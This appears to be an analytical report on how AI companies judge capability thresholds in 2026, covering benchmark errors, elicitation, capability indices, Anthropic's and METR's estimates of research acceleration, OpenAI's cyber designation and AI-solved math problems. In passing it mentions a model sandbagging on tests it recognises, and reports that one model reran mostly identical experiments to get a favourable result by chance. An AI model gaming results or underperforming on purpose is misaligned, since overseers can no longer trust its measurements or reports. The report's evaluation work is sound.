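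Physicists reviewed the 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found defects in 86 of them. After the review, one model's score on the physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. A model that answered the 116 questions without identified defects correctly but was marked wrong on the other 86 would have scored 57%, so a trigger set at 60% could have missed a model that made no mistakes in physics.

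On CritPt, a set of research-style problems, the same model's score rose from 32.3% to 87.5%. Most of this increase came from how the researchers ran and graded the test, since their procedure gave 82.6% before they repaired any questions. They reviewed 56 of the 70 problems, so the 32.3% and 87.5% scores do not cover quite the same set.

Chandra and colleagues had a similar experience with fresh problems. They initially marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then consulted the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. The corrected solutions matched the model's answers in every case. The final score of 49 out of 50 still comes from a single run, and the researchers can't rule out that answers leaked, because some experts had used AI tools to solve their problems.

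Developers of a benchmark can also badly underestimate its error rate. Epoch AI once had a random sample of FrontierMath problems reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, it reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised version, released in June, corrected or removed 42% of them. AI found many of the mistakes that human reviewers had missed, so answer keys may become more reliable, but only after models are good enough to check them.

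Errors in a benchmark's answer key mostly lower the scores of capable models. This is dangerous when a company is trying to rule out an ability, because a model that has the ability can appear to lack it. Audits may make this pattern look stronger than it is, because reviewers usually start with the answers marked wrong and seldom look for wrong answers marked right.

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because incomplete fixes can pass. If 30% of the public tasks are broken, the best model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

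### Weak elicitation

A low score can also mean that the testers did not draw out the model's full ability. Buntz (2026), in *Research & Development World*, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of working out unfamiliar interactive tasks, when it was connected through the benchmark's standard software. With a custom adapter, it scored almost perfectly (OpenAI's own figure is 99.9%). A trigger set at 80% would have fired only if the company had used the custom adapter.

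The number of attempts matters too. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of its two runs, but not the same six. An attacker who can try many times and recognise success needs the model to succeed only once.

Developers do not always make the effort needed to measure a model's full ability. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. A model that recognised a test and deliberately did badly would also be underestimated.

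Many models do better with more computing time, so more thorough testing costs more. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. A result that costs $9,000 today might therefore cost between $10 and $1,000 next year. A company that tests only on an ordinary budget may conclude that a model lacks an ability that customers will soon be able to afford to use.

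### Anthropic's tests for AI research

All this affected a real threshold, AI R&D-4, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Under the company's framework at the time, a model would cross this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic had a set of automated tests for ruling this out, but it reported in its *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) that the model had saturated most of them.

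In one of the tests, a model has to speed up a small program that runs on AI chips. Anthropic had estimated that making the program 300 times faster would take a human expert 40 hours. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with new supporting software. Under the standard set-up, its speed-up was less than half that, below the 300-times mark.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced its decision that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it repeated a warning from both models' system cards that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It said that ruling it out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

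Anthropic did not want to rely only on those assessments. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that February. The framework required an account of similar risks only after a model crossed the threshold, so Anthropic had in effect added an earlier trigger based on a comparison with an existing model.

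Such a comparison can outlast any single test, but the company still needs a way to tell when one model clearly exceeds another.

### Indices that outlast single tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on one scale by combining their results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the underlying approach. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and relates them to the model's score with an S-shaped curve:

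score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, Epoch AI can use their scores to estimate how much harder the new one is, and so compare models that have no test in common.

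The formula also shows why a nearly saturated test is a poor measure of capability. On a test with 41 equally weighted problems, going from 39 correct answers to 40 raises the estimated capability about seven times as much as going from 20 to 21. One lucky answer or faulty problem can therefore change the estimate a lot when a model's score is near the maximum.

The index still separated the leading models in September 2026, the month GPT-6 Astra saturated Tier 4. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The order depends on the subject. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics-only version of the index, but on the software version it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. The software score is probably more relevant to a threshold about automated AI research, and a general index would not show this difference.

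METR's time horizon uses a similar curve but measures difficulty in human working time. METR has people with relevant skills do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to its success rate:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

In this formula, t is the time a task takes a person, b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours, which is halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale because each is a factor of four away.

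The time horizon is attractive as a trigger because an hour of human work is easier to interpret than a point on an index. But measuring it requires some tasks that the model usually fails. If the model succeeds at nearly all the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the data and METR can only extrapolate. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes the time horizon as already saturated. The proposal to halt development at a horizon of two months would therefore need a new set of much longer tasks, and people would have to spend weeks or months on each to establish how long it takes. Before the time horizon saturated, its logarithm was also closely correlated with the Epoch index, so agreement between the two adds less evidence than it seems to.

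Benchmark indices may be most useful for detecting acceleration, and Anthropic has used the slope of one in a threshold decision. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, which would be quick enough to help with a threshold like Anthropic's. Real scores may be less orderly than simulated ones, especially if developers start optimising for the benchmarks in the index.

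Slopes are also hard to interpret because the size of a point depends on the assumptions behind the curve. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130. Unequal steps matter little for ranking models, but a claim that progress has doubled requires a point gained this year to represent the same increase in ability as a point gained last year.

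### What does it cost to renew a benchmark?

In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a May 2026 podcast from Epoch AI, which builds benchmarks, staff members Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski accept that new benchmarks cost more and more, but argue that the results also become more valuable as AI becomes more powerful. They point out that a careful test can last. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, took about two years to saturate, even though a new generation of reasoning models appeared during that time. Burnham adds that a benchmark saturated on the day of its release is still informative, since it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. That is a good reason to build such a benchmark, but it would give no warning as a trigger because it would fire on its first day.

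The podcast also gives an example of how hard it is to keep benchmarks ahead of AI systems. Adamczewski was developing MirrorCode, in which a model must recreate an existing program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. AI systems mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. One completed task would, at a guess, take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI.

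In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham calls the old design for reasoning tests obsolete. These tests used only text, were easy to grade, took people a few hours, and contained tasks that experts could do better than AI. Burnham suggests giving up at least one of these features. Each choice creates a problem for a company that wants a trigger. Longer tasks take more time to run, and work that is hard to grade needs judges, who may disagree. Tasks that no human can do include unsolved problems, so the benchmark starts to resemble a collection of discovery milestones.

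Checking the tasks takes a lot of skilled labour. OpenAI had three engineers review each of the 1,699 candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified, or about 5,100 reviews. In the later audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, which added more than 800 reviews. For SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each of 286 suspect tasks, adding another 1,430. Cottier estimates that thorough evaluation costs millions of dollars a year. The leading companies can afford that, and Burnham suggests judging the benchmarking budget as a share of their revenue.

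Time is a tighter limit, because if a benchmark takes six months to build and its scores are useful for six to nine, a company has to start on the replacement almost as soon as the first one is ready. Adamczewski guesses that AI roughly doubles the speed of benchmark development, and Burnham recommends releasing a few hard tasks early to see whether models can already do them. But faster work leaves less time for checking. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, then withdrew the recommendation after its own audit.

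A replacement benchmark also needs a new trigger level. An 80% score on SWE-bench Verified can't by itself be converted into a score on SWE-Bench Pro that indicates the same ability, so experts have to work out again which score suggests danger. A composite index could translate the old level into the new one if enough models had been tested on both benchmarks, but it would carry over any errors in the old level and in both sets of answers.

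## How did companies decide in 2026 whether a threshold had been crossed?

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model had not crossed its AI research threshold, but in November it told investors that the company had met the threshold. OpenAI had to decide over the summer whether its models had reached its Critical level for cyber risk, which it defines largely by what a model can do against real systems.

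### A bend in the index

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after it began using the model internally. The company's recent models had passed all but one of its automated research tasks, so the tasks no longer helped it decide whether a threshold had been crossed, and it looked at the pace of progress instead.

Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It plotted the scores of its record-setting models against time, fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Steady progress would give a ratio of 1. Anthropic tried three dates for the break between the lines and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

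A ratio near 1 would have been reassuring, because AI cannot have doubled the pace of progress if the pace has not changed. A high ratio was harder to interpret. Few benchmarks were difficult enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and the later line included so few models that one uncertain score could change its slope a lot. A different reasonable choice of benchmarks would also have changed the result. Anthropic did not know whether later models would stay on the steeper line.

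Anthropic still thought the bend needed explaining, and it argued that AI had not caused a doubling. It interviewed the people behind the advances that had improved the model, and they confirmed they had made those advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details were sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

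Anthropic also pointed out that the slope reflects how Mythos Preview was built, so any help from AI came from earlier models. This makes observed acceleration a poor basis for judging a new model, because Anthropic will already have used Mythos Preview to build a successor by the time the model's own contribution shows up in the index.

Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, though their answers varied widely. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall rate of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the rate this way would require making staff about 40 times as productive.

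Anthropic based the decision mainly on its staff's extensive use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final determination, reached this judgement by talking to employees and watching how they worked. Anthropic conceded that the basis for this judgement was hard to show to outsiders.

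The company published three examples of poor work by the model. In one, a user kept finding errors in a technical tutorial after twice asking the model to check its facts. In another, the model confidently gave two contradictory answers to a question that one quick test would have settled. In the third, it ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a favorable measurement by chance.

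These weaknesses would disqualify a human colleague, but a model with all of them could still speed up research considerably. Anthropic accepted that narrow abilities might do this without replacing anyone, but thought it unlikely and expected that abilities strong enough to do so would be "readily apparent on a qualitative basis". It held its overall conclusion with "less confidence than for any prior model".

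### Research wins that shrank on inspection

Anthropic's last argument concerned discoveries. In the first weeks of internal use, it heard several claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. It followed up on each claim and found that the contributions appeared to be real, but smaller or of a different kind than first thought.

Anthropic did not publish how many claims there were or what they were about, and it describes the findings only by type. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, and people had mistaken this for the model's own discovery. In others, it became unclear who deserved the credit after investigators reviewed the full history of the work.

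This is probably the closest any of the three companies has come to trying out a discovery trigger. If Anthropic's framework had required it to act whenever an AI independently made a major research contribution, the trigger would have fired several times in six weeks based on the first reports, but apparently not at all based on the investigations. People inside one of the leading AI companies made the early claims, and they overrated what the model had done even though they could see the work up close.

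Anthropic acknowledged that its investigations had a bias. It followed up only on claims that the model had achieved something important, so it could find that a contribution was smaller than claimed but could not discover one that nobody had noticed. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, and outsiders cannot repeat the investigations without knowing what the claims were.

External testers gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem whose unpublished solution depended on five key insights, a test that fell between a benchmark and a discovery. The model rediscovered four of the insights, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, implement and test those four.

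A test like this avoids the dispute over credit, because the model works without a human partner who might have supplied the idea. The test also showed that Mythos Preview judged the quality of its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The result may understate the model's ability because it had little time for experiments, or overstate it because the problem was unusually easy to check, which favours AI.

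### METR's criticism of the staff survey

Anthropic had relied on its employees' opinions before. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument was based partly on a survey of how staff used the model. In May, METR published a review of the argument that found the evidence inadequate.

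METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". More fundamentally, METR thought the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it automated all of it.

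The survey for Mythos Preview had similar limits. One of its 18 participants thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Even if the 18 were a random sample of staff, one "yes" would be compatible with anywhere from almost none to about 27% of all staff agreeing.

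METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but for different reasons. It had tested the model itself, and there had been no public reports of the model automating research in any important field. The lack of such reports is some evidence for a model that many customers have used for about three months. It would be much weaker evidence for Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, and no evidence for a model that a company has not yet released.

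The case in Anthropic's February report also depended heavily on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey itself.

### Just under two

By August, Anthropic had a stronger model, which it called Model 2 and did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had seen signs of acceleration in automated research but was not slowing development broadly. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic concluded in its new Risk Report that it had not met the research threshold, though with less confidence than before.

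The public version of the report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is about 1.5%, much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. Anthropic's wording was accurate, but it gave readers the impression of a margin that the company did not have.

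METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold, which it regards as an early warning. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

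### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published a broader study of whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

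METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, Anthropic's index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

Other ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The explanation matters for the threshold because 1.4 is well short of a doubling.

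Including Anthropic's newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who saw only the company's public models could make a case for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that the internal models make this reading untenable. Outsiders could therefore have missed the acceleration even with perfect benchmark data on every released model.

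METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, though factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

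Whether 1.7 is enough depends on how one reads Anthropic's policy. In April the company asked whether the bend in its index reflected an "AI-attributable 2× acceleration", a standard that 1.7 does not meet. The July version requires an overall doubling, of which automation plausibly supplies a substantial part. METR's estimate of AI's share easily meets the condition on automation, but it is unclear whether the overall estimate of 1.9, which has a wide interval, counts as a doubling.

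Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions. Mowshowitz infers that the private case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be so, but METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained quite unsure how to weigh it.

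### From faster progress to faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted material, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she also worked out how much AI must be helping individual researchers if overall progress has doubled.

If AI speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth of computing power, the pace of algorithmic progress has to more than double. Cotra estimates that it must increase by a factor of about 2.5 to 3, but uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it is due to AI.

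Researchers' labour is in turn only one of the things that produce better algorithms, since they also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function:

algorithmic progress ∝ (computing power for experiments)^½ × (research labour)^½

If computing power for experiments follows its previous trend, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, which gives a range of 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that the required uplift is perhaps 10 times after several months of acceleration. She compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic staff had informally reported an uplift of about 12 times from the company's internal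 models.

The figures of 10 and 12 are close, but Anthropic estimated in April that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40 times. An illustration in Anthropic's policy assumes that algorithms and computing power normally contribute equally to progress, so algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double. Under that assumption, 40 times the labour would triple algorithmic progress, which implies an exponent of about 0.3 rather than Cotra's 0.5.

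| Exponent on labour | Algorithmic speed-up from a 12-fold uplift | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.3 (implied by Anthropic's April estimate) | 2.1 times | 1.6 times |

The same staff reports would put Anthropic past its threshold on one assumption and well short of it on the other, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Nobody has published a measurement of the exponent that would show which assumption is right. The staff reports of a 12-fold uplift are also the kind of evidence METR criticised in May.

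Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer the uplift from the amount of code that Anthropic produces. He reasons that faster coding can raise a researcher's total output only so far if the rest of the job cannot be sped up. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, for example, output could at most double. A larger increase suggests that other parts of the job have sped up too, or that some of the extra code is of little use. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

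### Met on expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn. Zinner compared versions of its prospectus and found that the company's position had changed. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and "what we expect from future models" rather than on its observations of current ones.

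The day before, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not consider it close to replacing Anthropic's researchers. This is compatible with the prospectus, because the system card covers one model while the prospectus concerns the direction of the whole company. But together, the two documents mean that Anthropic met a capability threshold without identifying a model that had the capability.

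| Date in 2026 | Basis | Estimated speed-up | Judgement on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview | 1.86 to 4.3 times | Not crossed |
| August | Anthropic's Risk Report, public version | Less than 2 times | Not met |
| August | The same report, private version | Just under 2 times (1.97 on one indicator, by METR's calculation) | Plausibly above 2 times |
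| 5 November | METR's assessment and review | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Plausibly crossed by July |
| 10 November | Anthropic's prospectus | None published | Met, on expected progress |

The pace Anthropic measured in April was at least as fast, to within a few hundredths, as the pace METR found in November, though the estimates use different baselines and are not strictly comparable. The verdict changed because people's beliefs changed about what caused the acceleration and what would come next. In April, Anthropic traced the acceleration to human research and did not know whether it would last. By November, the faster pace had continued for a year, and METR attributed most of it to AI.

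Acting on expectations has a clear advantage because much of the evidence, as Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus, "is derived from lagging indicators", but it leaves outsiders with even less to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not describe them. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who did not read the prospectus could easily have missed the decision.

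The company said it was still evaluating the implications. Its policy includes plans to record critical AI development activity and to use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems inside the company.

### OpenAI's Critical cyber level

A single event can look like proof that a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber risk. A model can qualify either by exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or by inventing and carrying out new attacks.

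In July 2026 a security incident led to a dispute over whether an OpenAI model had met this definition. The part about new attacks sets no minimum number, so one complete attack might be enough to reach Critical. But a skeptic could question whether the target was well protected, whether the strategy was new or a competent use of known ones, and how much people had helped. No single incident could satisfy the part about exploits.

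Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview show that such questions are hard to answer even with good records. With minimal human guidance, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. But when Anthropic tested it 250 times on flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, almost every success relied on the same two flaws. External testers also reported that it found no new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated environment for running software safely). Counting distinct flaws or well-protected targets would have given a much lower figure than counting successful attacks.

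Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of these abilities, although its framework did not require it to. Real discoveries therefore changed a release decision without Anthropic having to decide whether they met a defined threshold.

OpenAI's position changed after July. In August, it had preliminary evidence that its unreleased Astra model might be Critical. It later concluded that it "cannot rule out" abilities at that level, and it designated Astra as Critical in September.

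The July dispute was about whether a model had done what the definition describes, while the later conclusion depended on whether OpenAI could show that a model was unable to do it. The threshold is much easier to meet under the later standard once models saturate the available tests, as Mythos Preview had by April on nearly all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations. A company in that position can either treat the model as dangerous or argue from incidents, and the July dispute suggests that arguing from incidents may be slow to produce an answer.

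The precautionary reading makes missing a crossed threshold less likely but a false alarm more likely. A false Critical designation would halt further development at OpenAI, though the company can limit the disruption by deciding which safeguards are adequate to resume it.

### Who decided, and how much room they had

Anthropic and OpenAI each made the final decision themselves. METR had unusual access at Anthropic and published its own estimate five days before the company announced that it had met the threshold. But METR had no power to decide whether the threshold had been met, and Anthropic controlled what METR could show the public. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group and the company's leaders made the decision.

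Vague wording sometimes favoured caution and sometimes delay. Anthropic's policy allowed it to conclude in April that a ratio of at least 1.86 was not a doubling caused by AI, and in November that it had met the threshold, before it had observed a doubling in any current model. OpenAI's use of "many" gave it grounds to deny that one incident was enough, but it could designate Astra without counting anything because it was willing to act on a possibility it could not rule out.

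Discoveries had limited influence on these decisions. Anthropic considered the research successes attributed to Mythos Preview but discounted them, and it cited no particular discovery when it changed its conclusion in November. At OpenAI, an event that resembled the definition led to disagreement, and the designation came two months later on broader grounds. A company that wanted discoveries to count for more would have to specify in advance how many it requires, how much human help it allows and who will examine the records.

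## What does solving an open problem measure?

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture, a claim by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) described the result as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. OpenAI published ten more results in August and papers on 372 open problems in October. To treat such results as evidence about a capability threshold, a company has to know how much ability they required and whether that is the ability the threshold describes.

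### Open problems are not always hard

Benchmark developers can measure how hard a task is by timing people on it, but nobody can do this for an unsolved problem. Mathematicians know how long a problem has been open and roughly how many people have worked on it, but a problem can stay open for decades because hardly anyone has tried to solve it.

Erdős's problems vary widely in this respect. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a catalogue of 1,217 of them, and 652 were still open in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom thinks that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website drew attention to them. Simple variations on known techniques were enough to solve them. The unit-distance conjecture, by contrast, was famous and had attracted many papers. Bloom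 roughly estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems as significant and difficult as the best of those still open.

Years of effort by experts are a better sign of difficulty, but they can also mislead. OpenAI's October release included a proof that Landau-Siegel zeros, which would have made prime numbers behave very strangely, do not exist. The number theorist Andrew Granville and others had tried to prove this for decades. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that within weeks, mathematicians working with AI had produced much simpler versions, one of them three pages long. The proof was hard to find but turned out not to need a long chain of reasoning, which a company choosing a trigger in 2025 could not have known.

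An open problem can also be solved only once. After a proof becomes public, later models may have been trained on it, so the company needs a new problem of equal difficulty and can't check that the difficulty is equal.

### Missing attempts

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao observed that "successes are announced and failures are not". According to Adamczewski and Bloom in *FrontierMath Erdős*, he also complained that companies often leave out what the attempts cost, how much mathematicians guided the model, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that companies rarely try different models on the same problems, so nobody can tell when the ability first appeared.

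OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the problems in the company's August release had seen no progress on their main result for at least ten years. OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

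OpenAI disclosed more with its October release, saying it had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The release had results for 372 of them, or 9%. But *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI claims full solutions to only 63% of the 372, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. Outsiders can't tell whether the rates conflict without knowing which problems each figure covers and what counted as success.

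The number of attempts matters more as attempts get cheaper. Suppose a model above a threshold would solve 10% of a certain kind of problem, and a weaker model 1%. Given 4,000 problems each, they would solve about 400 and 40. A trigger that required a single solution would fire for both. If their developers published only the ten best results, the two models might look similar.

### Epoch AI's open problems

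Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) presents a benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems as "something of a 'denominator'" for such claims. It is separate from the original FrontierMath, whose problems had known answers. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board of three rated how notable a solution would be. Epoch AI uses four tiers:

| Tier | Standard |
|---|---|
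| Moderately interesting | Someone posed the problem at least ten years ago, and at least two independent teams have worked on it |
| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy if their median output were of this calibre |
| Major advance | The median person in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note |
| Breakthrough | A candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics |

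The tiers rate significance, which experts can judge in advance more easily than difficulty. Epoch AI accepts only problems whose solutions a computer program can check, so that it doesn't depend on human graders. It runs each leading model four times per problem, with up to a million tokens (pieces of text) of output per run.

Automatic checking limits what the list can measure. Most of the problems ask for a specific object or algorithm, because a program can confirm that an object has the required properties but usually can't confirm that none exists. Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution its programs could accept, so even a perfect mathematician would fail some. Epoch AI also retires each problem once someone solves it and gives no percentage scores for individual models.

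The benchmark had 50 problems at the end of July 2026. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that the first problem solved, in the pilot version, was a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and had tried several times to prove. Brian had rated it moderately interesting. In July, however, Epoch AI removed a hypergraph problem, apparently the same one, because "in hindsight" it was not notable enough. If a company's safety framework had named that problem as a trigger, the company could have argued after it was solved that it was a poor choice.

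In August Epoch AI provisionally credited an AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. In September, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that people had solved with indispensable help from AI, and applied it to several. Another FrontierMath problem amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in papers dated 4 December.

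Since June, Epoch AI has not shown failed attempts on its website. Because the list is fixed, still no one can choose the problems after seeing the results, but readers can no longer see which problems each model tried and failed to solve.

### Sixty-eight problems at $300 each

A second Epoch AI benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, provides a fuller record. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person settled them. A model must write its proof or disproof in Lean, software that checks every step. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with a $300 budget, 72 hours of working time and no human guidance.

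Only GPT-6 Astra solved any of the problems. Epoch AI then gave the same model more attempts and larger budgets, and other people and companies worked on them too. The last figure in the table comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) and counts solutions found with or without AI. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release.

| Who tried | Budget | Solved out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
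| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | $300 per problem | 0 each |
| GPT-6 Astra, official run | $300 per problem | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all of Epoch AI's attempts | Over $220,000 in total | 5 |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | Unknown | 17 |

Epoch AI concluded in September that AI breakthroughs were "real but still fairly uncommon". Less than two months later, someone had solved a quarter of the problems on the list. The September finding was accurate for one model, at one budget, when proofs had to be written in Lean. Writing a proof in Lean can add an enormous amount of work. OpenAI's written disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive an advanced result that the paper could cite.

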